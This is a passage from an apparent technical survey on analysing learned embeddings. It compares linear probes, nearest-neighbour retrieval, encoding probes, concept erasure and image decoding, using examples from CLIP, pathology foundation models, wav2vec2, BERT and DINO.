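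The number of examples explains some of the difference. When the emotion data was cut to about 1,000 vectors, the gains fell to +0.081, +0.046 and +0.077. With only the 600 first-turn vectors, covering all 30 personas, the gain was 0.089 for Llama and about zero for the other two models. With so few examples of each persona, the probe may not find reliable directions among several thousand dimensions. If a supervised-subspace test fails on a small dataset, the failure is therefore weak evidence against this explanation of why a probe and retrieval disagree.

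The conversations differed from the sentences in length, in having instructions that set the persona, and in combining several attributes. Sun and colleagues did not vary these separately, so it is also unclear which difference matters. The study is still good evidence that low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't mean that a model fails to distinguish what they represent.

### Which colour belongs to which shape in CLIP

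CLIP is an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on image-caption pairs so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. A person can then search a set of captions for the one whose vector is closest to the picture's.

This search often fails when the captions differ only in which attribute belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, gave CLIP pictures of two objects with a correct caption and a swapped one, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". The caption with the higher cosine similarity was the correct one 56% of the time on CLEVR, a collection of simple coloured shapes, and 51% and 50% of the time on PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, two collections of rendered animals. CLIP seemed to represent each scene as a bag of words, a list of colours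 and shapes that doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape.

Yet linear probes recovered the combinations from either encoder alone. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a separate probe for each object, for example to predict the colour of the cube. The probes were 96%, 99% and 95% accurate on image embeddings from the three collections, and at least 99% accurate on text embeddings. Guessing would have been 12% or 25% accurate, depending on the number of possible attributes.

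A probe can succeed where retrieval fails because retrieval compares vectors from different encoders. Suppose the image encoder gives a picture the vector $(1, b, 0)$ and the text encoder gives a caption the vector $(1, 0, b)$, where $b$ is 0.3 for one pairing of colours and shapes and −0.3 for the other. A probe on either encoder can read $b$ perfectly. But the dot product of picture and caption is 1 whether the pairings match or not, because the encoders store $b$ in different coordinates. Swapping the caption's second and third coordinates makes the dot product 1.09 for a match and 0.91 for a mismatch.

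Koishigarina and colleagues tried the same repair on CLIP. They left both encoders frozen and trained a matrix $A$ to transform the text vector, so that the score became

$$\langle f_{\text{image}}(x),\, A f_{\text{text}}(t) \rangle .$$

Training included swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy on test pictures rose from 58%, 53% and 50% to 95%, 97% and 94%. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image and text probes also rose after the transformation, from between 0.09 and 0.20 to between 0.65 and 0.78.

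The improvement was smaller on real photographs. On ARO, a benchmark of altered captions, accuracy on attributes rose from 63% to 69% and on relations from 63% to 82%. The transformed vectors were also slightly worse for classifying pictures of single objects. The matrix was trained on the correct pairings, so its success is a supervised result, like retrieval after projection onto a probe direction.

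High probe accuracy could in principle come from the probe rather than the encoder. To check this, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders from scratch to report which attributes were present, without linking them to objects. Probes for the pairings scored 66% on the image version and 85% on the text version, well below CLIP, so a long vector doesn't by itself guarantee high probe accuracy. But the control is not a true bag of words. If an embedding recorded only which colours were present, a probe could name the cube's colour correctly only half the time when there were two differently coloured objects. Both scores are higher than that, so the control encoders evidently kept some information about pairings without being trained to do so.

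A visual search task gives stronger evidence. The pictures contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half also contained one red sphere, which added no new colour or shape to the scene. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. Comparing the vectors with captions did no better than chance, and neither did a classifier on a randomly initialised CLIP.

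In May 2026 the same researchers, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, reported in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one component per object. They estimated the component for "red cube" by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain a red cube. In one collection, sums of such components explained up to 84% of the variance in image vectors, compared with up to 71% for sums of separate components for colours, shapes and other attributes. The pairing of attributes within objects therefore accounts for roughly an eighth of the variance, which a probe can use easily but a similarity score can miss.

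Uselis and colleagues then subtracted components from the embeddings and trained new probes on what remained. Removing the attribute components lowered probe accuracy from 94% to 5% for single attributes, but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects. Removing the object components lowered accuracy for objects to 1%. Probes on an untrained image encoder reached 71% for objects, so not all of CLIP's 96% is due to training.

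They also investigated why the two encoders disagree. A sum of separate attribute vectors cannot represent pairings, because

$$u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{sphere}}$$

is the same for a red cube with a blue sphere as for a blue cube with a red sphere. The encoder has to add something specific to each pairing. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of each scene's attributes, and tested them on objects whose combination of attributes was new. For image encoders, the predicted vectors identified the right objects less than 20% of the time, even with large networks. CLIP apparently has no simple rule for combining a colour with a shape. The image and text encoders may each have learned the combinations case by case, which would give them little reason to agree.

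Some embeddings do not have this limit. Models that the researchers trained from scratch on synthetic scenes learned to handle new combinations once they had seen enough of the possible objects, typically 30% to 50%. Their embeddings fitted a rule that multiplies each object's attribute vectors coordinate by coordinate and then adds the products. Under this rule, a red cube with a blue sphere gets a different vector from a blue cube with a red sphere. The same rule failed on CLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix still succeeded, perhaps because their CLEVR test did not require handling new combinations.

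### When neighbours beat the probe

Nearest-neighbour retrieval sometimes does better than a linear probe. In *DINO-MX*, Gokmen and Bumgardner (2025) tested frozen image encoders on BloodMNIST, a set of microscope pictures of eight types of blood cell. With a DINO encoder, the probe scored 71% and retrieval scored 97%. With a small DINOv2 encoder, the scores were 34% and 94%. They concluded that the embeddings contain "rich, non-linear structures" that linear classifiers cannot capture.

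Curved class boundaries can make a linear probe fail where retrieval succeeds. If one class forms a small disc and another a ring around it, no straight line separates them, but each point's nearest neighbours share its label. This is less likely in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. If the pictures form tight clusters in general position, a linear probe can separate the classes however the clusters are labelled, provided the clusters outnumber the dimensions by at most one. With 768 dimensions, that allows up to 769 clusters across the eight cell types.

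A comparison with the medical-image benchmark of Doerrich and colleagues points to a badly trained probe instead. They used the same type of DINO encoder on the same dataset, also without changing it:

| Picture width in pixels | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| 64 | 97.2% | 93.0% |
| 128 | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| 224 | 98.7% | 96.8% |

At the larger sizes, nearest-neighbour retrieval scores about the same as in *DINO-MX*, but the probe scores 27 points higher than it did there and outperforms retrieval. A nearly straight boundary must therefore separate the cell types well. Even after Gokmen and Bumgardner adapted the whole encoder to the blood-cell images, their probe reached only 95%.

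In the skin-lesion results in *DINO-MX*, the probe on a small DINO encoder had an accuracy of 0.66, a precision of 0.43 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.52. A classifier that always predicted the most common class, which made up 66% of the pictures, would score 0.66, 0.44 and 0.52 if the averages were weighted by class size. The probe had probably learned little beyond which class was the most common. *DINO-MX* describes the probe as a single linear layer but gives no learning rate, training length or regularization penalty for it.

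Nearest-neighbour scores may also be too high in some cases. On tissue slides, retrieval with frozen encoders reached 98% to 99%, while the best fully trained network in Gokmen and Bumgardner's comparison scored 91.1%. Near-duplicate images across the reference and test sets could inflate the retrieval scores, so the split also needs checking.

In Doerrich and colleagues' benchmark, the probe usually beats retrieval. With DINO, the probe averaged 85.1% over 12 datasets at the largest image size, against 81.9% for retrieval. The clearest exception is SAM, an encoder trained to outline objects, where the probe scored 61.2% and retrieval 72.0%. The reason may be curved boundaries between classes, or features whose scale did not suit the probe's training settings. A well-tuned nonlinear probe would help distinguish these explanations. If it also scored far above the best linear probe, the boundaries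 would probably be curved.

### What to check first

Faced with a disagreement, a researcher can work through the possible causes from the cheapest to the most informative:

1. **Compare like with like.** Use the same layer, pooling, labels and split for both readouts, keep related examples together, and score both by accuracy or balanced accuracy. If the search compares two encoders, such as CLIP's, repeat it within one of them.

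2. **Tune both readouts on validation data.** Standardise the coordinates, try several penalties and train the probe until its loss stops falling. The loss of a logistic regression has no false minima, so a poor fit to the training data means that the settings are wrong or the classes are not linearly separable. For the search, try several distances and numbers of neighbours.

3. **If the probe still wins, change the distances.** Check for hubs, then search again with standardised vectors. If the gap closes, the scale of the coordinates was the cause.

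4. **Run the supervised-subspace test.** Fit the directions on training data, search among held-out examples, and compare the result with the same number of principal components. If only the probe's directions help, the property is accessible but contributes too little to the full distance. If they don't help, there may be too few labels, or the probe may be memorising, which a selectivity test can reveal where examples come in groups.

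5. **If the neighbours still win, train a nonlinear probe.** If it catches up with them, the class boundaries are probably curved. If it doesn't, look again for near-duplicates between the reference and test sets.

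## Measuring how strongly a property shapes the embedding and whether it is used

A property can be easier to decode than another without mattering more to the encoder, as Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Decodability*. They trained linear probes on wav2vec2, a self-supervised speech encoder that computes a vector for each short frame of sound. The probes' balanced accuracy was 94.5% for identifying the speaker and 70.3% for identifying the phone, or speech sound.

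The two tasks have different baselines. Always naming the most common speaker would be right about 0.4% of the time. Each figure also comes from the layer where that probe did best. Speaker accuracy peaked at layer 12, where phone accuracy was 46.3%, and phone accuracy peaked at layer 9, where speaker accuracy was 63.6%.

Even at a single layer and with equal baselines, a probe's accuracy would not measure how strongly a property shapes the embedding. In the earlier example with 100 nuisance coordinates, a probe could identify swans perfectly although the label explained only 0.01% of the embedding's variance. Comparing the strength of two properties requires a common scale, such as the same list of neighbours or the same total variance.

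### Tissue against hospital

Researchers have studied such a comparison most thoroughly in pathology, where encoders turn tiles, small square images cut from microscope slides of tissue, into embeddings. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves differences in the images that are unrelated to disease. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 encoders on data from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part in the study, the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. One classifier built on such embeddings labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it associated the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.

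The robustness index measures which of the two properties does more to determine a tile's neighbours. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced it as a ratio. For every tile, they found the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and computed

$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same tissue class}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same hospital}},$$

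adding up both counts over all tiles. Kömen and colleagues' benchmark, PathoROB, uses a later form that counts only informative neighbours. These match the tile in exactly one of the two properties. With $SO$ for the number with the same tissue but another hospital, and $OS$ for the number with other tissue but the same hospital, the index is

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}.$$

Suppose a tile shows a tumour from hospital A, and its ten nearest neighbours are as follows:

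| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 5 | 3 |
| Normal tissue | 1 | 1 |

Eight neighbours share the tissue and six share the hospital, so the original index is $8/6 \approx 1.33$. The later index is $3/(3+1) = 0.75$. The five tumour tiles from hospital A count in both the numerator and the denominator of the original index, which pulls it towards 1. With 45 more of these tiles, the original index would be $53/51 \approx 1.04$, while the later index, which leaves them out, would stay at 0.75.

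On the original scale, Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only one of ten encoders to score above 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. De Jong and colleagues also looked at tiles that a vote among neighbours had misclassified. If hospitals had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for the wrong label would have come from the tile's own hospital. For Phikon-v2's closest neighbours, the figure was over 95%.

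With the mix of hospitals in De Jong and colleagues' dataset, an embedding that ignored hospitals and was organised entirely by tissue would score about 4 on the original ratio. They write that the ratio would go to infinity, but some neighbours would still share the tile's hospital by chance. An embedding without any information about either property would score about 1.

The later index also needs a chance level. In a dataset with $T$ tissue classes, $C$ hospitals and equal numbers of tiles for every combination, random neighbours would give

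$$\mathrm{RI}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{C-1}{(C-1)+(T-1)}.$$

This value is 0.5 for Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles with two classes and two hospitals, but 0.29 for a set of oesophagus tiles with six classes from three sources. The same score can therefore mean different things on different datasets.

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, by Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), reports the later index for 20 encoders. Here are five of them on Camelyon. The accuracies are balanced and come from a vote among the 11 nearest neighbours:

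| Encoder | Tissue accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Robustness index | Tiles with an informative neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 31.4% |
| Midnight-12k | 97.6% | 97.7% | 0.478 | 19.8% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | 9.6% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 16.9% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | 12.1% |

Both properties are easy to read from all five encoders, yet the index ranges from 0.013 to 0.806. Ranking the 20 encoders by hospital accuracy gives almost exactly the reverse of their order on the index (rank correlation −0.95). But the accuracies are so close to 100% that they give little indication of how much the neighbourhoods differ.

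### The choice of neighbourhood size

The last column of the table shows a problem with the index. A tile counts only if at least one of its neighbours is informative, and most tiles have none. UNI's score is computed from fewer than a tenth of the tiles, and the selection of tiles differs between encoders.

This happens because of how PathoROB chooses the number of neighbours, $k$. For each encoder, it finds the $k$ that gives the best tissue accuracy, then uses the median of these values for all encoders. On Camelyon the median is 11. But 86–93% of the tiles in such small neighbourhoods have the same tissue and come from the same hospital, and the index ignores them. The first informative neighbour typically appears at about rank 149. For Hibou-L, the nearest tile with the same tissue from the other hospital typically ranks 9,089th among 20,400 tiles. Nearly all tiles from the same hospital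 are closer, whatever tissue they show.

A larger $k$ includes more tiles but describes a wider area. If $k$ covered the whole dataset, every encoder would score about the chance level. $k$ has no standard value. De Jong and colleagues used 50, *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25, and PathoROB's procedure gives 61 for the oesophagus tiles and 71 for a set of four cancer types. Phikon-v2 scores 0.019 on Camelyon, 0.550 on the cancer types and 0.741 on the oesophagus tiles, so an index is hard to interpret without its dataset and $k$.

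Grisi and colleagues first tried giving closer neighbours more weight, which changed scores on Camelyon by at most 0.07. They then replaced the fixed neighbourhood with a margin for each tile, called CRoMa. Let $d_{SO}$ be the mean distance to the five nearest tiles with the same tissue from another hospital, and $d_{OS}$ the mean distance to the five nearest with other tissue from the same hospital. The margin is

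$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}.$$

A tile's margin is positive if tissue matters more for that tile and negative if the hospital does. For example, if the same tissue from the other hospital is at distance 0.2 and different tissue from the same hospital is at 0.3, the margin is 0.2, which is Virchow2's median on Camelyon. Hibou-L's median is −0.44, so for a typical tile, different tissue from the same hospital is less than half as far away as the same tissue from the other hospital.

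CRoMa gives every tile a margin, which reveals weaknesses that an average would hide. Virchow2 ties for the highest median margin on Camelyon, but 12.9% of its tiles still have margins of zero or below. For all 20 encoders on all three datasets, the average margin among the worst tenth of tiles is negative. However, CRoMa adds little to the index for ranking encoders, since the two rankings on Camelyon have a correlation of 0.95.

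Both measures help predict how a classifier will use the embedding. Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise tissue while making tissue and hospital increasingly correlated in the training data. They tested the probes on balanced data from the same hospitals. Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across the three datasets, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 for the index. The margin's correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.85 for hospitals absent from the training data, where other differences also affect accuracy.

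Developers can change the balance by training an encoder further. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. They also clustered Phikon-v2's Camelyon embeddings and compared the clusters with hospital and tumour labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The extra training lowered the score for hospital from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the score for tumour from 0.00 to 0.67.

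*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a similar result for seven encoders that were trained to give matching tissue similar embeddings across stains and scanners. The index rose by between 0.05 and 0.37, while the average accuracy of nearest-neighbour votes on tissue changed by at most half a percentage point. The gains in the index may be slightly overstated, because the researchers also used it to choose which version of each encoder to keep.

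All these measures require labels for both properties, so they cannot detect the influence of a property nobody has recorded. A "hospital" label also combines the effects of scanner, stain and tissue preparation. The measures compare only two properties at a time and do not show how much of the embedding either explains.

### Predicting the embedding from known features

An encoding probe addresses this last question. Like the encoding models of neuroscience, it predicts the embedding from features of the input. Shen and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and measured the unexplained variance on test data:

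$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}.$$

Here $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared prediction errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of squared deviations from the mean. They fitted the probe with all the features, then removed one set, such as speaker identity, and fitted it again. The increase in UV is the variance that only this set explains. The increases are on the same scale because every set is used to predict the same vectors.

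The method also shows overlap between features. Suppose an encoding probe for the swan photographs uses many features, among them "swan" and "water", and leaves 60% of the variance unexplained. Without "swan" this rises to 62%, without "water" to 63%, and without both to 75%. Removing the features separately therefore adds 2 and 3 points, but removing both adds 15. Either feature could explain the other 10 points, so the regression cannot attribute them to one or the other. Removing only one feature at a time would make both look unimportant.

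In their May 2026 study, Shen and colleagues applied this to three versions of wav2vec2: the original self-supervised encoder, one further trained to transcribe speech, and one further trained to identify speakers. They described about 230,000 frames by their acoustics (25 measurements such as pitch and loudness), phone probabilities, speaker identity, and features of the words and grammar.

At every layer of the original encoder, removing either acoustics or phones increased the unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did. So speaker identity contributed less to the embedding despite its higher probe accuracy. The ordering was the same in the version trained for transcription, where speaker identity contributed even less.

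The version trained to identify speakers was very different. In its last four layers, the full set of features explained most of the variance. Removing speaker identity left almost all of that variance unexplained, while removing phones or acoustics had hardly any effect. An ordinary probe could still identify phones in those layers more accurately than always choosing the most common one, although phones were far from the dominant property there.

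The same method helps test whether a model represents grammar or only words that tend to have a particular grammatical role. In BERT and in the original and transcription versions of wav2vec2, removing grammatical features raised the unexplained variance even when the probe still had a vector for each word. Grammar therefore explained some variance that the word vectors did not, though less than the words did.

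Comparisons between different features need caution, because a feature described by more numbers can explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the same number as the acoustic measurements, the vectors' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. With ten numbers, it fell to 29%. Comparing the same feature across encoders is safer, as with speaker identity in the three versions of wav2vec2. The ridge probe also misses nonlinear relationships between the features and the embedding.

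A property's share of the variance also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. In the swan example with 100 nuisance coordinates, standardising the coordinates would raise the label's share from 0.01% to about 1%, although the embedding would contain the same information. A researcher should therefore report shares of variance for the vectors that the next stage of the system receives.

### Predicting clusters from labels

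*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) also predicts from labels to embeddings, but first sorts the embeddings into $K$ clusters by distance. A linear classifier then predicts a picture's cluster from all its known labels, such as its objects, materials and textures. The score estimates the mutual information between clusters and labels. As in Pimentel and colleagues' inequality, the classifier's loss on held-out pictures is used in place of the true remaining uncertainty about the cluster, so the estimate is on average too low.

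A reverse probe can reveal combinations of properties that ordinary probes miss. Suppose pictures of red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles form four equally large clusters, and no straight line separates red from blue. A linear probe for colour then does no better than chance. But colour and shape together determine the cluster, so the reverse probe can recover the full 2 bits.

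Laina and colleagues found that this score ranked self-supervised image encoders in a similar, but not identical, order to linear probes. Encoders whose training involved clustering generally scored higher. The score rises with the number of clusters, so comparisons need a fixed $K$. Like retrieval, the method relies on distances and can miss a property that accounts for very little of the embedding's variance.

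### Erasing a property to test whether it is used

None of these measures shows whether a system uses a property. That takes an intervention, such as the repeated erasure that Belinkov describes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) applied it to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe with weights $w$ to read a property, then removed the direction it used from every vector:

$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot z}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

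They repeated this until linear probes did no better than always choosing the most common class. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measured how often it produced the correct word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because removing many directions does some damage to the predictions whatever information those directions contain.

Erasing part of speech (12 classes) required removing 264 of 768 directions and reduced BERT's accuracy at reproducing the words of an unmasked sentence from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. Probes could also decode whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy against a baseline of 59%, but erasing this property left word accuracy practically unchanged (94.0% before, 94.2% after). So both properties could be decoded, but only erasing part of speech affected BERT's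 predictions.

The main objection to erasure is that it also removes whatever is correlated with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe is likely to rely partly on other features, even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Erasing the probe's direction can then damage those other features while leaving some of the property behind.

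A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding is +1 for swans and −1 for everything else, and another is +1 for water and −1 for grass, each with added noise of standard deviation 0.3. As in the earlier example, half the pictures show swans, and water appears in 95% of those and 10% of the rest. A product sorts pictures into "water" and "grass" using only the sign of the water coordinate, and is right almost every time.

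Now a researcher erases "swan" by removing the direction from the average non-swan to the average swan. The two averages differ by 2 in the swan coordinate, but also by 1.7 in the water coordinate. Removing this direction shrinks the water coordinate of a typical swan on water from 1 to about 0.09, so the noise often changes its sign. The product's accuracy falls to about 67%, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the product relied on swans.

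Removing a random direction from a long embedding would hardly affect the product, so that control would not reveal the error. It helps to use equal numbers of examples from all four combinations of subject and background, as when training a probe. The averages then differ only in the swan coordinate, and erasing that coordinate leaves the product's accuracy unchanged.

Later methods do less damage. *LEACE*, by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), gives a formula for the smallest change that prevents every linear probe from reading a property. The change makes the average vector the same for every class. For 12 parts of speech, this requires removing at most 11 directions rather than 264. But the change can still affect correlated properties. If swan pictures have more water on average than other pictures, making the averages equal also alters the water coordinate.

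Kömen and colleagues tried a practical version of this test in pathology. They used stain normalisation, which makes image colours more alike, and batch correction, which reduces differences between hospitals in the embeddings. These methods made hospital-driven errors less likely but did not eliminate them. This suggests that classifiers were using the hospital signature, though such corrections can also remove real differences if one hospital treats more serious cases.

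If erasing a property doesn't change a system's output, that is weak evidence that the system doesn't use the property. Linear erasure leaves nonlinear information that later layers may be able to use. Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers usually intervene on features they have already found through regression or clustering, so they may never test features those methods miss. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effects of others, making it look like the only cause. Changing a property to a specific new value is a more demanding test than erasing it, because the output then has to change in a predictable way. One way to do this is to steer a model with edited explanations of its activations.

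### Computing on content that ordinary analysis cannot find

Homomorphic encryption, which Lampinen and colleagues use as an extreme case, shows how completely these methods could fail. A simple cipher, for example, hides a number between 0 and 99 by adding a secret random key and keeping the last two digits. With the keys 58 and 79, the numbers 3 and 4 become 61 and 83. A machine without the keys adds these to get 144 and keeps 44. Someone who knows the keys can subtract their sum, 137, from 44 to get −93, then add 100 to return to the range from 0 to 99. The result is 7, the sum of 3 and 4, although the machine handled only encrypted numbers.

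This cipher encrypts each number with a new random key, so an encrypted number on its own contains no information about the original. Fully homomorphic schemes can reuse one secret key and carry out any calculation made up of additions and multiplications. The encrypted data then determine the content, so the content is present in the sense of mutual information, but recovering it without the key is computationally infeasible. Decrypting any intermediate result would give the corresponding step of the ordinary calculation.

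Suppose a network used encrypted internal vectors to record whether a picture showed a swan. Probes and retrieval would both fail, and an encoding probe would find that "swan" explained none of the variance. A researcher who tried to erase the property would find no direction to remove, and might conclude that the network didn't use it, even if every output depended on it.

Replacing a swan's whole encrypted vector with a goose's would still change the output from "swan" to "goose". This would show that the output depends on the vector, but not how the vector stores the difference. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend characterising a system's behaviour as completely as possible, as well as its representations. If a network reliably distinguishes swans from geese and none of the features found so far explains how, the analysis has missed something.

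## Decoding an embedding into an image

Probes and erasure need properties that somebody has already labelled. Suppose some of the swan photographs carry a photographer's watermark, and the embedding encodes it. A probe can't reveal this without labels for watermarks, and retrieval can reveal it only if the reference set contains other watermarked pictures. A decoder that turns embeddings back into pictures needs no labels, and the watermark may appear in its output even if nobody was looking for it.

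Decoding is difficult mainly because many different pictures can have almost the same embedding. A decoder that produces one picture per embedding and minimizes squared error will produce the average of all the pictures that fit. If the embedding of a swan photo doesn't encode which way the swan faces, the average has a faint neck on each side. A generative decoder can avoid this averaging by randomly sampling fitting pictures one at a time.

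### Many pictures from one embedding

Bordes and colleagues built such a decoder to compare backbones with projectors. Their representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM) works as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the embedding $h$ of every training picture.
2. Add random noise to the pictures, from a little to so much that nothing else remains. Train a network to predict the noise from the noisy picture and $h$.
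3. To decode an embedding, start from pure noise and repeatedly remove some of the predicted noise, giving the network the same $h$ at every step.
4. Repeat this with new starting noise and compare the resulting pictures.

A perfect diffusion model conditioned on $h$ would sample from all the natural images that the encoder maps to $h$. Bordes and colleagues therefore treat features that stay constant across samples as encoded in $h$, and features that vary as not encoded. Backbone and projector embeddings each need a separate diffusion model.

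Agreement among samples is stronger evidence of what an embedding encodes when there are more samples. Bordes and colleagues show seven samples per embedding in one comparison and three in another. If an embedding left two options equally likely, three samples would all agree 25% of the time and seven would all agree 1.6% of the time. If one option had a probability of 90%, seven samples would all agree 48% of the time.

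Bordes and colleagues checked the samples by encoding them again and ranking 50,000 validation pictures by distance from each sample's embedding. The original picture had a mean rank of 1.00 for DINO and Barlow Twins, 1.01 for SwAV and 1.16 for SimCLR, so it was nearly always the nearest. The mean rank was 5.65 for an encoder trained with labels. Bordes and colleagues suggest that such an encoder gives similar vectors to many pictures of the same class, so a small error is enough to change the nearest neighbour.

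A rank of 1 shows that a sample's embedding is close to the original's, relative to the other pictures, but not that the samples cover all the pictures that fit the embedding. A decoder that always returned the same fitting picture for a given embedding would pass the check, and every property would look encoded because it stayed constant across samples. The check also can't detect invented detail that the encoder ignores, because such detail doesn't change the embedding. Detecting it requires separate controls.

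Variation across samples can also mislead. In the earlier example with 100 nuisance coordinates, the swan label contributed so little to distances that a sample could show a goose and still have the swan photograph as its nearest neighbour. The samples would include both swans and geese, even though a linear probe could tell the two apart perfectly.

### What backbones and projectors keep

Samples from backbone embeddings varied little, and even the animal's pose and size stayed the same. Samples from projector embeddings varied much more and kept mostly the general content. This fits the projectors' lower linear-probe scores.

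Bordes and colleagues also altered a picture before encoding it. They shifted it vertically, zoomed in and out, and removed or changed its colours, then checked whether the samples changed in the same way. A matching change is stronger evidence than a feature staying constant within one set of samples. The decoder receives only the embedding and random noise, so a consistent difference between samples from two embeddings must come from the embeddings.

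With DINO and SimCLR backbones, the samples followed changes in the object's scale, the background colours, and whether the picture was grey or coloured, so the backbones had not become invariant to these changes despite their training. The samples did not follow vertical shifts, perhaps because these backbones end by averaging over all positions in the picture. The projectors still encoded scale but had mostly lost the other two properties, although SimCLR's projector kept some information about the background.

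The decoder can also show what a probe is responding to. When a linear probe was very confident about a picture's class, all the images the decoder generated from that picture's embedding belonged to that class. When the probe was very unsure, the generated images seemed to come from several classes.

Bordes and colleagues also combined decoding with retrieval. They took the SimCLR embedding of a dog wearing clothes and found its nearest neighbours, only one of which showed a clothed dog. When they zeroed the coordinates that were most often non-zero among these neighbours, the decoder produced various clothes without a dog or the original background. In this example, the information about clothing lay largely in coordinates that the neighbours did not share.

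A poor image may be due to the decoder rather than the embedding. An RCDM trained on ImageNet could hardly reconstruct the flat, coloured maps that label the regions of street scenes. Bordes and colleagues trained another RCDM on such maps, using the same DINO encoder, which had been trained only on ImageNet. The new decoder reproduced the maps almost exactly, so the embeddings already contained the necessary information.

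### Decoding every patch

RCDM decodes a single vector per picture. Representation autoencoders, which became popular in 2025 and 2026, decode the vectors of all the patches. Developers build them mainly to generate images, but the reconstructions also show what information frozen encoders keep.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, froze several encoders and trained a vision transformer to turn their patch vectors back into pixels. The training loss combined the average pixel difference between each picture and its reconstruction, the difference between their features in a trained network, and a term from another network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real pictures. This last term pushes the decoder towards realistic output.

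For a 256 by 256 pixel image, the base-sized DINOv2 produces 256 patch vectors of 768 numbers each. That is 196,608 numbers, the same as the number of colour values in the image, so if a reconstruction lacks detail, it is not because the embedding has too few numbers.

Zheng and colleagues scored the reconstructions by rFID, the Fréchet inception distance between reconstructed and original pictures. To compute it, they passed both sets through an image classifier called Inception and compared the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of its features:

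$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A score of 0 means that the two sets have the same means and covariances. These are the results for three encoders and for SD-VAE, a widely used autoencoder whose encoder was itself trained for reconstruction:

| Encoder | rFID (lower is better) | Linear probe on ImageNet |
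|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2-B (trained with captions) | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

MAE has the best reconstructions and DINOv2 has the best probe accuracy, so one score can't be used in place of the other. The rFID also depends on the decoder. The same DINOv2 vectors gave an rFID of 0.58 with a smaller decoder.

### Realistic pictures with the wrong pixels

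rFID compares the set of reconstructions with the set of originals, but never compares a reconstruction with its own original. A decoder that produced exactly the original images but matched them to the wrong inputs, such as a teapot for a swan, would have an rFID of 0. An rFID of 0.49 therefore doesn't by itself show that DINOv2's patches preserve nearly everything.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares each reconstruction with its original, pixel by pixel. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

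$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Higher is better, and each extra 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error.

*DecQ* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both rFID and PSNR for the same type of autoencoder. With frozen DINOv2 patches, rFID was 0.69 and PSNR was 19.13 dB. SD-VAE had a similar rFID of 0.61 but a PSNR of 26.90 dB, which means its squared error was about a sixth as large, although it stores each picture in only 4,096 numbers.

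At 19 dB, a typical pixel is off by about 28 of 255 brightness levels. A uniform colour shift of that size would produce the same score, and the picture would still look like a photograph of the same scene. Wang and colleagues find colour shifts in these reconstructions, along with lost texture.

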